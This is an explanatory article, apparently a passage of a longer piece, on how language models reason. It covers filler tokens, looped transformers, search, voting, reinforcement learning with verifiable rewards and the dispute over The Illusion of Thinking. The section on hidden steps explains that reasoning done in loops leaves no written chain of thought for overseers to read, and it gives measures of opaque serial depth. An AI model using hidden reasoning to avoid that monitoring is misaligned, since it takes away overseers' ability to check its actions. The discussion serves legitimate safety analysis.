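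Newer models do much better. For *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, published in December 2025, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt collected 907 fairly easy competition problems, mostly from an American middle-school contest and Hungarian high-school contests. Each prompt included ten other problems with bare answers and an instruction to reply with only a number. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 got 45% right this way. With up to 12,000 tokens of written reasoning, it got 91%.

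Greenblatt also tried adding text that gave no new information. Adding the numbers 1 to 300 after the problem raised Opus 4.5's score to 51%, and repeating the problem so that it appeared five times had the same effect. With the repeats, the model could work out how many ways there are to handcuff an octopus's eight tentacles in pairs (7 × 5 × 3 = 105), but it still failed to count the eight three-digit palindromes that are multiples of 11.

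Filler tokens let a transformer do more computation in parallel, because each one gives every layer another position to compute at, but they do not add layers. *Pause Tokens Strictly Increase the Expressivity of Constant-Depth Transformers* (2025) proves that enough filler tokens let a log-precision transformer with a fixed number of layers solve any problem in TC0. Such a transformer still cannot solve problems outside TC0, because filler tokens do not carry results from the top layer back to the bottom.

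On generated arithmetic problems with five to seven operations, showing the problem ten times raised Opus 4.5's accuracy from 46% to 60%. The same repetition raised the accuracy of Google's Gemini 3 Pro from 53% to 68%, but filler tokens lowered it to 32%. Greenblatt notes that the benefits may come only from better arithmetic, even on the competition problems.

To compare models over time, Greenblatt estimated how long a problem can take a person before a model is unlikely to solve it without written reasoning. Opus 4.5 estimated how long each problem would take a typical qualifier for the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong high-school students, but nobody timed students on the problems. Greenblatt then fitted a curve for each model to find its horizon, the time at which its success rate fell to 50%. *Measuring no CoT math time horizon (single forward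 pass)* (CoT is chain of thought, or written reasoning) reports that Opus 4.5's horizon was 3.5 minutes and that horizons doubled about every nine months.

In September 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported a much larger jump. It put the horizon at 30.9 minutes for GPT-6 Astra and 3.6 minutes for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). That is about three doublings from one model to its successor, which would have taken more than two years at Greenblatt's rate.

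The institute had limited time for testing and warned that Astra may have seen some of the problems in training. Greenblatt had the same difficulty with better-known problem sets, including past AIME papers. Opus 4.5 answered 80–90% of those immediately, however hard they were, which suggests it had memorised many of them. Even so, Astra can probably solve considerably harder problems in one pass than earlier models could. The institute separately concluded that the model had a "greatly increased ability to reason within a single forward-pass".

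### Steps without words

Developers can also give a model more sequential steps without making it write more text. A looped transformer sends its intermediate numbers through the same layers several times before it outputs a token. Sebastian Raschka, who writes about the design of language models, describes several examples in an article on Astra.

| Model | Distinct layers | Loops | Layers applied per token |
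|---|---|---|---|
| Nanbeige4.2-3B | 22 | 2 | 44 |
| Ouro-Thinking 2.6B | 48 | 4 | 192 |
| Geiping and colleagues' model, at 32 loops | 8, of which 4 repeat | 32 | 132 |

Looping saves memory because the model stores each layer only once, but 22 layers used twice still take about as much computation as 44 separate ones. A model with a fixed number of loops is still a fast system, though a deeper one, and the TC0 limit still applies. If the number of loops can grow with the difficulty of the problem, the model is deliberating without writing out intermediate steps.

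Jonas Geiping and colleagues designed their 2025 model to let users choose the number of loops. They varied the number at random during training, and the trained model could run with 8, 32 or 64 loops. It can also stop looping on a token once another loop barely changes its probabilities for the next token. Performance on a test of everyday knowledge levelled off after about eight loops, while scores on school maths problems and programming tasks improved with more.

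*Beyond Parameters*, a 2025 study that Raschka also describes, similarly found that reusing layers barely changed how much a model could memorise but improved its answers to maths problems with several steps. This fits the idea that parameters store knowledge and depth supplies the steps for using it.

Another approach is to carry a model's internal numbers from one step to the next. When a model writes a token, it reduces thousands of numbers in its last layer to one choice from a vocabulary. Coconut, which Shibo Hao and colleagues introduced in 2024, skips this choice for some steps and feeds the numbers directly into the next pass. The passes still happen one after another, so the model gains sequential steps as it would by writing. In the original experiments, Coconut did better than written reasoning on a logic task that required search, but worse on school maths problems.

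The full-bandwidth transformer, a version of this idea from August 2026, combines the last layer's numbers with the token the model has just written. Raschka reports that a base model with a billion parameters wrote shorter reasoning on a maths test without losing accuracy. The difference in length disappeared after the researchers trained the model to follow instructions.

Small recursive models rely most heavily on looping. Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau's Tiny Recursive Model (2025) has about 7 million parameters, compared with billions in most language models. It starts with a draft answer and a set of hidden numbers, then applies the same small network repeatedly to improve both. It solved 87% of the very hard Sudoku puzzles it was tested on. However, it needs separate training for each kind of puzzle and has no general knowledge. Its results show that repetition can replace size on a narrow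 task, but they provide little evidence about broader ones.

### Hidden steps in frontier models

In early September 2026, the technology publication The Information reported that OpenAI had used looping in Astra. Developers read models' written reasoning to check for unauthorised actions, and Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model could make future…*, describes experts' concern that reasoning in loops leaves no text to read. Several were less worried about Astra itself than about other companies copying the technique and taking it further.

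OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replied that the depth of the company's current frontier models, including Astra, "is within a factor of two of GPT-4". He did not explicitly confirm that Astra uses loops. Raschka thinks it probably does, but points out that Pachocki's statement would also fit a model with up to twice as many ordinary layers. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* gives a guess of three or four loops, based on the same statement.

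How much a model can work out unseen depends on more than its number of loops. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) proposes measuring the longest chain of computation a model can carry out without readable intermediate steps, and calculates upper limits on this length for Google's Gemma models. In an ordinary transformer, a chain longer than one pass has to go through written tokens. In some looped designs, early loops on one token can use results from later loops on previous tokens, so the hidden chain can keep growing as the text gets longer, even if each token gets only a few loops. OpenAI has not published enough about Astra's design to show whether it works this way.

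It is also unclear how much of Astra's jump in unwritten maths comes from depth. A modest increase in depth could matter a great deal on some problems. In the card example, doubling the rounds from ten to twenty raises the longest list from about a thousand swaps to about a million. But competition problems rarely split up so neatly, and Raschka attributes Astra's general performance mainly to better training methods and data. If that is also true of its unwritten maths, the model has learned to do more with each layer, and a limit on depth will not by itself keep hard reasoning in the written text.

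## How machines are made to deliberate

Running a network many times gets around the limit on a single pass, but the extra runs help only if the system uses them well. Tree search uses them to explore possible continuations of a position or plan, and sampling uses them to make separate attempts at the same problem. A reasoning model, meaning a language model trained to produce a long chain of thought before answering, uses them for one long attempt.

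### Tree search

A typical chess position has about 30 legal moves, so there are about 800,000 possible sequences for the next four moves, two for each side. AlphaZero, a program DeepMind introduced in 2017, uses a trained network to choose which sequences to examine. For any position, the network outputs an estimate of how the game will end and a prior probability for each legal move, which reflects how promising the move looks before any search.

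The search repeats a short cycle. The program follows promising moves from the current position until it reaches a position it has not evaluated. It runs the network once there, then adds the estimated result to the running average for every move along the path. At each position on the way, it picks the move a with the highest total of:

Q(a) + c × P(a) × √N / (1 + N(a))

Q(a) is the average result so far for move a, from the point of view of the player choosing. P(a) is the network's prior, N(a) is the number of times the search has tried the move, and N is the total number of tries across all moves. The constant c sets how strongly the program favours moves it has tried less.

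Suppose c is 1.5, results run from 0 for a loss to 1 for a win, and the search has made 100 visits to a position with three legal moves.

| Move | Prior | Visits | Average result | Exploration bonus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 69 | 0.56 | 0.129 | 0.689 |
| B | 0.30 | 24 | 0.52 | 0.180 | 0.700 |
| C | 0.10 | 7 | 0.40 | 0.188 | 0.588 |

The program tries B next because B has had fewer visits, even though A has the better average and the higher prior. If the network rates the new position at only 0.20, B's average drops to 0.507 and its total to 0.681, so the program tries A next. When the search ends, the program plays the move with the most visits.

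Search can greatly improve a network's play. DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero had a rating of 3,055 when it chose moves directly from its network and 5,185 when it also searched. But the search depends on the network. If the network gives a strong move a very low prior probability, the program may take a long time to try it, and if the network misjudges the positions that follow, the program may reject it.

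Tree search is harder to apply to language. In *Tree of Thoughts* (2023), Shunyu Yao and colleagues had GPT-4 propose several next steps at each point and rate them. The method solved 74% of puzzles in a game where players combine four numbers to make 24, compared with 4% for an ordinary chain of thought. The Chinese company DeepSeek tried tree search while developing its reasoning model R1 and reported that it did not scale well. Text has far more possible continuations than a board game, and DeepSeek found it difficult to train a network to score half-finished reasoning.

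### Sampling, voting and checking

A language model usually picks each token at random according to the probabilities it assigns, so it can answer the same question differently each time. In 2022, Xuezhi Wang and colleagues proposed sampling many chains of thought and keeping the most common final answer. With 40 samples, this method raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM model on a set of school maths problems from 56.5% to 74.4%.

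If a model gets a yes-or-no question right 60% of the time and its attempts are independent, the majority answer from three attempts is right with probability 0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4, or about 65%. With 101 attempts, the majority is right about 98% of the time. If the model is right only 40% of the time, the majority of 101 is right about 2% of the time. When there are many possible answers, the right one wins if it gets more votes than any wrong answer, even if it gets less than half.

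In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) applied voting to every step of the Tower of Hanoi. The player of this puzzle moves a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n disks takes 2^n − 1 moves, which is 1,048,575 for 20 disks.

Their system made a separate model call for each move and kept sampling until one answer led every other by k votes. If the right answer has a probability of p and there is only one wrong alternative, the right answer wins with probability:

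p^k / (p^k + (1 − p)^k)

A model that gets 99% of moves right would almost certainly fail within the first thousand if it had one try at each. By this formula, requiring a lead of three votes gives it about a 34% chance of finishing all million moves, and a lead of four gives it about 99%. The actual system also discarded answers with warning signs such as bad formatting. It solved the 20-disk puzzle without an error and did not need a reasoning model to do so.

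The method works only if the right answer is the most likely one at every step. *LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026) tested it on Checkers Jumping, a puzzle in which two blocks of pieces swap sides on a one-row board by sliding and jumping. Models made almost no errors on most moves but were wrong more than half the time on a few hard ones, where extra votes made the wrong move more likely to win. With voting, GPT-5.2 solved the puzzle in 96% of runs with 16 pieces a side but never with 15.

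Pushkin and Abbé then had the model write out eight moves at a time whenever its votes disagreed. This let it detect moves that led to problems, and it solved both sizes every time.

If a reliable checker can pick out the right answer, a model needs to produce it only once in many attempts. A model that solves a problem in one attempt out of ten has a 1 − 0.9^20, or 88%, chance of solving it at least once in 20 attempts. In *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), Bradley Brown and colleagues reported that an open model fixed 15.9% of a set of software problems in one attempt, but for 56% of them at least one of 250 attempts worked. In areas without automatic checks, the gains from choosing answers by voting or learned scoring levelled off after several hundred attempts.

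The checker has to be very accurate when right answers are rare. If one answer in a hundred is right and the checker accepts 1% of the wrong ones, about half the answers it accepts are wrong.

### Training a model to reason

Sampling and search leave the model as it is. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) changes the model so that a single attempt is more likely to succeed. DeepSeek's January 2025 report on R1 gave the first detailed public recipe for a leading reasoning model. The core of it is a loop:

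1. The model writes several attempts at the same question, each with reasoning and a final answer. DeepSeek used 16.
2. A program checks each final answer against the known one, or runs tests if the answer is code. A right answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns 0. DeepSeek added a reward for putting the reasoning and the answer in the required format.
3. The program compares each reward with the others in the group. The advantage of attempt i is Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean) / standard deviation.
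4. An update raises the probability of every token in attempts with a positive advantage, and lowers the probability of every token in the rest.

For a group of four attempts at 17 × 24, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, excluding the format reward.

| Attempt | Final answer | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 408 | 1 | +1.73 |
| 2 | 398 | 0 | −0.58 |
| 3 | 418 | 0 | −0.58 |
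| 4 | 384 | 0 | −0.58 |

Training reinforces a correct attempt more strongly when correct attempts are rare in its group. If three of the four attempts had been right, each would have had an advantage of only +0.58, and the wrong one would have had −1.73. If all four had been right, or all four wrong, every advantage would have been zero and the model would have learned nothing from the group. Training questions therefore need to be ones that the model sometimes gets right and sometimes gets wrong.

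The comparison is crude, because every token in an attempt gets the same advantage. The update rewards useless lines in the first attempt and penalises correct lines that came before a mistake in the others. Over many questions, however, steps that tend to lead to right answers are rewarded more than they are penalised.

To keep any one update small, the method limits how far it pushes each token. If ρ is the token's new probability divided by its old one, training maximises:

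min(ρ × A, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A)

The clip function keeps ρ between the two limits. With ε at 0.2, if a token in the successful attempt started at a probability of 0.20, this formula stops raising that probability once it reaches 0.24. If a token in a failed attempt started at the same probability, the formula stops lowering it once it falls below 0.16. DeepSeek also penalised the model for drifting too far from a reference copy.

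DeepSeek first applied this loop directly to a pretrained model, with no worked examples of reasoning. The resulting model, R1-Zero, improved from 15.6% to 71.0% on the 2024 AIME, and voting over 64 answers raised that to 86.7%. Its chains of thought became much longer during training without any instruction to write more. They were also hard to read and sometimes mixed languages.

To make R1, DeepSeek first trained a pretrained model on a few thousand readable examples of long reasoning. It then ran the reinforcement learning loop, adding a reward for keeping to one language. It used the resulting model to generate many solutions and kept about 600,000 good ones. DeepSeek combined these with 200,000 examples of writing, factual questions and other tasks, and trained the original pretrained model on them all. A last round of reinforcement learning covered general requests as well as reasoning.

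In that last round, learned reward models scored helpfulness and harmlessness, which no simple program can check. DeepSeek had avoided learned reward models for reasoning because a model can find ways to score well without solving the problem. RLVR is therefore easiest to apply in mathematics and programming, where reliable checks are available. Researchers still dispute whether RLVR creates new abilities or makes existing ones more dependable.

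Later methods kept the attempts and the check but changed other parts of the loop. DAPO, which ByteDance and Tsinghua University published in 2025, skips groups in which every attempt gets the same reward. Shim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *When2Think*, trained a model to choose between answering directly and reasoning first, and gave correct answers a bonus for brevity. For answers with reasoning, the bonus is proportional to:

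exp(−α × T / τ)

T is the number of tokens in the attempt, τ is the average number a reference model used on the same question, and α is 0.9 times the reference model's success rate. If the reference model always solves the question, increasing a correct attempt's length from τ to 2τ reduces its bonus by 59%. If the reference model succeeds one time in ten, the reduction is only 9%. Shim and colleagues also standardised rewards across different questions in a batch, so a question can still affect the update when all the attempts at it succeed.

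### Fast judgment inside deliberation

All three methods rely on a learned network to propose steps and usually to score them. AlphaZero's network does both. In voting, the model's own probabilities determine the score, because the answers it is more likely to produce get more votes. A reasoning model effectively scores its work as it writes, by going back over a doubtful line or by stopping. An outside check can replace some of this scoring, but in R1's main training loop it covered only the answer and the format, not the intermediate steps.

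Making each fast step slightly more accurate can let a model complete much longer deliberative tasks. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) calculated this effect for a model that gets each step right with probability p and never corrects an error. The longest task it can finish half the time has about ln(0.5) / ln(p) steps, which is 69 steps at 99% accuracy and 693 at 99.9%.

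Real models' error rates vary. Sinha and colleagues gave models a list of words, each paired with a number, then told them which words' numbers to add to a running total. Models that answered without reasoning, including larger ones, made more new mistakes when the record of earlier turns contained mistakes, but reasoning models did not.

Reasoning also let models complete far more steps in one reply. DeepSeek-V3 could not complete four steps without a chain of thought, while R1, which DeepSeek trained from the same base model, completed more than 100. GPT-5 completed more than 2,100. A long task requires good single steps, but training in how to use them clearly matters too.

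### Where deliberation helps little or hurts

Before reasoning models became common, *To CoT or not to CoT?* (Sprague et al., 2024) reviewed more than 100 papers on chain-of-thought prompting and tested 14 models on 20 sets of questions. It reported large gains on mathematics and formal logic and very small ones elsewhere. On MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, as much as 95% of the gain came from items where the question or the model's response contained an equals sign. This fits the idea that written steps help when one result depends on another, whereas a model that doesn't know a fact usually can't work it out by writing more.

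Reasoning can also make answers worse. In *Mind Your Step (by Step)* (2024), Ryan Liu and colleagues tested models on tasks that people do worse on when they think aloud. One task was to judge whether strings of letters fit a pattern that is easier to pick up from examples than to describe. OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model, scored up to 36 percentage points lower than GPT-4o, which answered directly.

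More often, reasoning wastes computation, a problem researchers call overthinking. The 2025 benchmark S1-Bench consists of questions that small ordinary models can answer easily. On average, reasoning models' replies were 15.5 times as long as the small models', partly because the reasoning models kept checking after reaching the right answer.

Training models to reason only as much as they need has had mixed results. Shim and colleagues trained a small version of R1 with 1.5 billion parameters. Afterwards, the model solved 56% of the 2024 AIME problems at least once in three tries, up from 46%, and used 28% fewer tokens. Its accuracy also rose on easier school maths problems, but it wrote 78% more than before.

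The brevity bonus may explain little of the reduction in tokens on AIME. DeepScaleR-Preview was trained with reinforcement learning on the same problems without that bonus, and it scored 58% on AIME with even fewer tokens.

A fast model can also monitor a slow one. *SOMA* (Qian, Shi and colleagues, 2026) pauses a reasoning model about every 256 tokens. A second model, Jev, then estimates the probability that the first has reached an answer and is rechecking it for no specific reason. Jev returns this probability in one call instead of writing text. If the probability is above 50%, SOMA inserts a reminder that the checking may be redundant. If enough further evidence builds up after the reminder, SOMA ends the reasoning and asks for the answer.

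SOMA cut token use in two 8-billion-parameter reasoning models by 36% and 16%, while their average accuracy rose by less than half a point. The token count excludes Jev's calls, and some scores fell, including the first model's score on a set of 500 maths problems, which dropped from 96.2% to 94.8%. Still, the result suggests that a quick judgment is often enough to detect when further reasoning is no longer useful.

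### The dispute over *The Illusion of Thinking*

The opposite problem, reasoning that fails on hard questions, caused a much louder argument. In June 2025, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, tested reasoning models on four puzzles whose size they could increase step by step. The researchers, all at Apple, used the Tower of Hanoi and Checkers Jumping along with two others:

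- In River Crossing, actors and their agents share a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too.
- In Blocks World, the player rearranges stacks of blocks by moving only the top ones.

Shojaee and colleagues compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without reasoning, and DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3. On small puzzles, the models without reasoning did as well or better with fewer tokens, while the reasoning models often found the solution early and then explored wrong ones. Reasoning helped on medium puzzles, but beyond a certain size the accuracy of both kinds of model fell to nearly zero. Near that point, the reasoning models began to write less, though most were still well below their output limits. Giving them the solution method in the prompt made almost no difference.

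Shojaee and colleagues suggested that current approaches may face "fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning". *A Knockout Blow for LLMs*, an opinion piece in Communications of the ACM, went further and called the chances of models like Claude or o3 reaching AGI "truly remote". It noted that Herbert Simon had solved the Tower of Hanoi with AI in 1957, but acknowledged that many people fail the puzzle with eight disks.

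A reply came within days from Alex Lawsen, who credited Claude Opus with most of the writing. Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, made three main objections:

- Listing every move takes about 10 tokens per move, so the largest Tower of Hanoi puzzles would not fit within the models' output limits. Models sometimes stopped early and wrote that they were doing so to save space.
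- River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs with a boat that holds three, yet the Apple team had counted failures on these puzzles against the models.
- Asked to write a program that solves the 15-disk Tower of Hanoi, several models nearly always succeeded, in under 5,000 tokens. Lawsen ran only a small number of trials.

The objection about River Crossing was right, and Shojaee and colleagues dropped the cases with six or more pairs. They noted that models mostly failed from three pairs on, even though the three-pair solution takes only 11 moves. Output limits explain much less of the failure. An eight-disk Tower of Hanoi solution has 255 moves, or about 2,550 tokens by Lawsen's estimate, and the models could use up to 64,000. Lawsen conceded that accuracy collapsed well before the limit, but argued that models stopped because they misestimated how many tokens they could use.

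The programs suggest that the models had learned the method. However, the Tower of Hanoi program is a textbook exercise that probably appeared many times in their training data. Shojaee and colleagues said they had ruled out tools for this reason, to test whether models could carry out the steps themselves.

Later experiments supported parts of both positions. In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time to avoid long outputs. The model still began to fail at the Tower of Hanoi at around eight disks. But it reliably solved River Crossing with 100 pairs and a boat for four, which takes about 200 crossings, and had far more trouble with five pairs and a boat for three. With a boat for four, one pair can ferry the others across in a simple repeating pattern. The number of moves is therefore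 a poor measure of a puzzle's difficulty.

Lawsen's claim that models gave up too soon also held for some models. *Lost in Context* (Igbinedion, Ross and colleagues, 2026) sorted failures on Tower of Hanoi puzzles of up to 12 disks by whether the model tried and made an error, or stopped and wrote that the task was too long.

| Model | Share of failures in which it stopped |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 73% |
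| DeepSeek-R1 | 66% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 42% |
| o4-mini | 20% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 11% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5% |

The top two are the reasoning models that the Apple team studied most closely, so much of the reported collapse probably came from the models' tendency to stop. They might still have failed had they continued. Further training on successful solutions without such statements cut this behaviour by more than half.

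The difficulty at which performance collapses has also changed with newer models. In *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026) tested six reasoning models on nine puzzles and found that each puzzle had a difficulty level at which most of the models failed. The levels are too coarse to locate the limits precisely, but the results show that the models' abilities were uneven across puzzles. GPT-5 Pro solved logic problems up to the sixth level but failed the Tower of Hanoi at the fourth, where Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 succeeded.

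The best evidence of progress is in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025). They generated 360 new planning problems of eight kinds, including Blocks World with up to 477 blocks, and gave the models no tools. GPT-3.5 solved none and GPT-4.1 solved 20. DeepSeek-R1 solved 157, GPT-5 205 and Gemini 3.1 Pro 245. The best specialised planning program, which uses search, solved 234 with a limit of 30 minutes per problem.

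Corrêa and colleagues then replaced every meaningful name in the problems with random letters, and Gemini 3.1 Pro still solved 231. In its reasoning, it recognised four of the eight kinds of problem, so familiarity may have helped with those. On the other four, it solved only seven fewer than it had with the original names. These results are hard to reconcile with a fundamental barrier at the puzzle sizes where R1 had failed.

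Gemini led overall but did worse than the same planning program on problems about planetary rovers, solving 16 of 45 compared with the program's 31. When the planning programs solved a problem, they typically needed only seconds on a single processor core, while the language models used orders of magnitude more energy.

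## Does reasoning training add ability or draw it out?

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) can reward a right answer only if the model produces one. A pretrained model may already be able to reason well but rarely do so. In that case, reasoning training mostly makes good reasoning more frequent, and most of the ability comes from fast learning from data during pretraining. Alternatively, reasoning training may teach the model new methods.

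OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, leans towards the view that reasoning training draws out ability. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), he writes that AI developers' many techniques are mostly "harnessing" intelligence that comes from training a predictor on a very large body of data. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, similarly says that pretraining gives a model knowledge and that later training, including RLVR, lets the model access it.

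Reinforcement learning can create ability in some settings. AlphaGo Zero started from random moves, without any human games, and became stronger than any human player. It could learn even from random play because every game of Go has a winner. But a language model may fail every attempt at a hard maths problem, which leaves RLVR with no correct answers to reinforce.

### Counting successes over many attempts

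Researchers look for hidden ability by giving a model many attempts at each problem. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. To estimate it, they sample n answers, count the number c that are correct, and calculate:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. If 2 of 10 sampled answers are correct, there are 120 ways to choose three of the ten, and 56 of them contain no correct answer. Pass@3 is therefore 1 − 56/120, or 53%.

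Training can raise a model's average score when it gets one attempt per problem but lower it when it gets many. Suppose training raises a model's success rate on problem A from 30% to 90% but lowers it on problem B from 2% to zero. The table shows the average pass@k for the two problems.

| Attempts (k) | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 45% |
| 4 | 42% | 50% |
| 8 | 55% | 50% |
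| 128 | 96% | 50% |

### Base models that catch up

Yang Yue and colleagues found this pattern in real models. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (2025), they compared pretrained "base" models with the same models after RLVR. Most were Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, and the tests covered mathematics, programming and questions about images. The RLVR versions did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models usually overtook them when both were given tens to hundreds of attempts.

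On a set of programming problems, RLVR raised a 7-billion-parameter model's pass@1 from 23.8% to 28.1%. With 128 attempts per problem, the base model solved about 50% of the problems and the trained model solved 42.8%. On the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME, another base model solved 23 at least once in 1,024 attempts, while its trained version solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved.

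Yue and colleagues also found that the base models assigned fairly high probabilities to the trained models' answers. They concluded that RLVR had made the models better at finding solutions they could already produce, but had narrowed the range of problems they could solve.

In *Reasoning with Sampling* (2025), Aayush Karan and Yilun Du got a similar improvement with no further training. Their method favours answers to which the base model already gives high probability, by raising the probability of each whole answer to a power. If three answers have probabilities of 40%, 30% and 30%, raising these to the fourth power and rescaling them gives 61%, 19% and 19%. An approximate version of this method raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH500, a set of 500 maths problems, from about 50% to 75%, compared with 79% after RLVR. The method needs much more computation for each answer, but it shows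 that much of the gain on these problems was available without changing the model.

### Lucky guesses and missing checkers

A high pass@k can come from guessing. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so guessing at random 1,024 times would give a 64% chance of hitting the right answer at least once. Yue and colleagues read some of the base models' solutions to hard problems and found valid reasoning in most cases. Guessing is also unlikely to explain the programming results, because a program has to pass several tests.

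Xumeng Wen and colleagues (2025) proposed a stricter measure that counts an attempt only if both the answer and the reasoning are right, with a language model judging the reasoning. By this measure, a trained 32-billion-parameter model stayed ahead of its base model on the 2024 and 2025 AIME, even with 1,024 attempts. Some of the base model's apparent ability on these problems was probably luck, though the result depends on how well the judging model could spot errors.

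One genuine success in a thousand attempts is of little use without a very accurate checker, and voting among the answers will almost always pick a wrong one. For someone who needs a single answer, a model that is right 60% of the time has an ability that a model right 0.1% of the time lacks.

The distinction still matters for explaining where ability comes from. If the base model can already solve a problem occasionally, pretraining must have given it what it needs to do so, even if only reasoning training made it reliable enough to use.

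### What longer training can add

Because errors compound over a long solution, making familiar steps more reliable can let a model solve problems it could not solve before. At 50% accuracy per step, a model has about a one-in-a-billion chance of completing 30 steps without an error. If training on shorter problems raises its accuracy to 90%, the chance rises to about 4%. The original model would not have solved such a problem in any practical number of attempts, even though the training only improved steps it could already perform.

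*ProRL* (2025), by Mingjie Liu and colleagues at Nvidia, tested whether longer and more varied training could produce gains of this kind. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek's R1 for more than 2,000 steps on 136,000 problems in mathematics, programming, science, logic and following instructions. A reference copy of the model limits how far it can drift during training, so they periodically replaced that copy with a more recent version to keep the model learning.

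First-attempt accuracy rose by about 55 percentage points on logic puzzles and about 15 on mathematics. On some puzzles the trained model succeeded where the starting model had failed on every attempt, which contradicts the idea that RLVR can never extend the range of problems a model can solve. The gains were largest where the starting model was weakest. On some maths tests, pass@k at high k stayed flat or fell, as Yue and colleagues had found.

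The starting model in *ProRL* had already learned from reasoning generated by the full-size R1. Yue and colleagues had found that this kind of training, unlike RLVR, extended the range of problems a base model could solve. The experiment therefore shows that reinforcement learning can add ability to a model that already reasons at length, but it doesn't show how much RLVR could add to a model that has only been pretrained.

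Lifan Yuan and colleagues, in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (2025), used invented functions to rule out solutions remembered from pretraining. They first taught a model what each function did to a string of letters, then used reinforcement learning to train it on combinations of two. The model got better at longer combinations it had never practised. Training on single functions alone did not have this effect, so the model seems to have learned a general way of combining them.

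### What the starting model needs

Charlie Zhang, Graham Neubig and Xiang Yue controlled the earlier training too, by training small models from scratch on artificial arithmetic problems of known difficulty in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (December 2025). Reinforcement learning raised pass@128 when the practice problems were slightly beyond what the model had mastered, but did little when they were already easy or far out of reach. Models transferred a skill to a new kind of story problem only if they had seen some examples of that kind in pretraining, though about 1% of the data was enough.

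This may explain some of the disagreement. Popular maths tests may be poor at revealing new abilities, because developers have already trained their base models on a lot of similar material. Logic puzzles with unusual rules leave the models more to learn.

How well a model does after reinforcement learning depends on its reasoning habits as well as its knowledge. In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (2025), Kanishk Gandhi and colleagues used the same reinforcement learning to train two 3-billion-parameter models to combine a set of numbers to reach a target. Qwen2.5 reached about 60% accuracy and Llama 3.2 about 30%. Before this training, Qwen checked its work and went back when an approach failed more often than Llama did.

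Gandhi and colleagues then trained Llama on artificial examples of reasoning that contained these habits, and reinforcement learning went on to improve it about as much as it improved Qwen. Examples with wrong final answers worked nearly as well as correct ones, so the habits mattered more than whether the answers were correct. Adding text with similar habits to Llama's pretraining also helped. Reinforcement learning can therefore improve a base model much more when the model's training data includes plenty of written reasoning.

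Some models improve even when rewards carry no information about which answers are right. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao and colleagues, 2025) reports that RLVR raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH500 by 29 points with correct rewards and by 21 points with random ones. Shao and colleagues traced the effect of random rewards to the rule that limits the size of each update, which tends to reinforce whatever the model already does often. Qwen often reasoned by writing code, which suited these problems, and training made it do so more. Llama models gained little or nothing from random rewards.

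Memorisation may also have contributed. When Mingqi Wu and colleagues gave the same Qwen model the first 60% of each MATH500 problem, it completed the rest word for word in 55% of cases, but it completed none of the problems in a newer test. On freshly generated arithmetic, the model improved steadily only when the rewards were correct. Results from Qwen2.5 on older maths tests, which include much of the evidence on both sides, may therefore overstate how much ability the model already had before reasoning training.

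### Similar losses, different scores

Evidence about the leading commercial models comes from pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts unseen text. In November 2026, OpenAI published the losses of 13 of its base models on a private collection of its own code. OpenAI reported them as log-perplexity, another name for the average cross-entropy loss per token. A loss of 0.90 means the model typically gives the correct next token a probability of about 41%.

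Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied in December. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) points out that pretraining loss doesn't measure what a model gains from reinforcement learning afterwards. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Kaplan compared OpenAI's losses with scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

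| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

The index combines results from many tests into one number and gives more credit for success on harder ones. Its zero point is arbitrary, so a score of 149 does not mean "17% more capable" than a score of 127. Epoch AI, the research organisation that created the index, fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The 22-point gap between GPT-4o and o3 is slightly larger than the 20-point gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. Epoch AI puts o3 at 147 on its own version, close to Anthropic's figure of 149.

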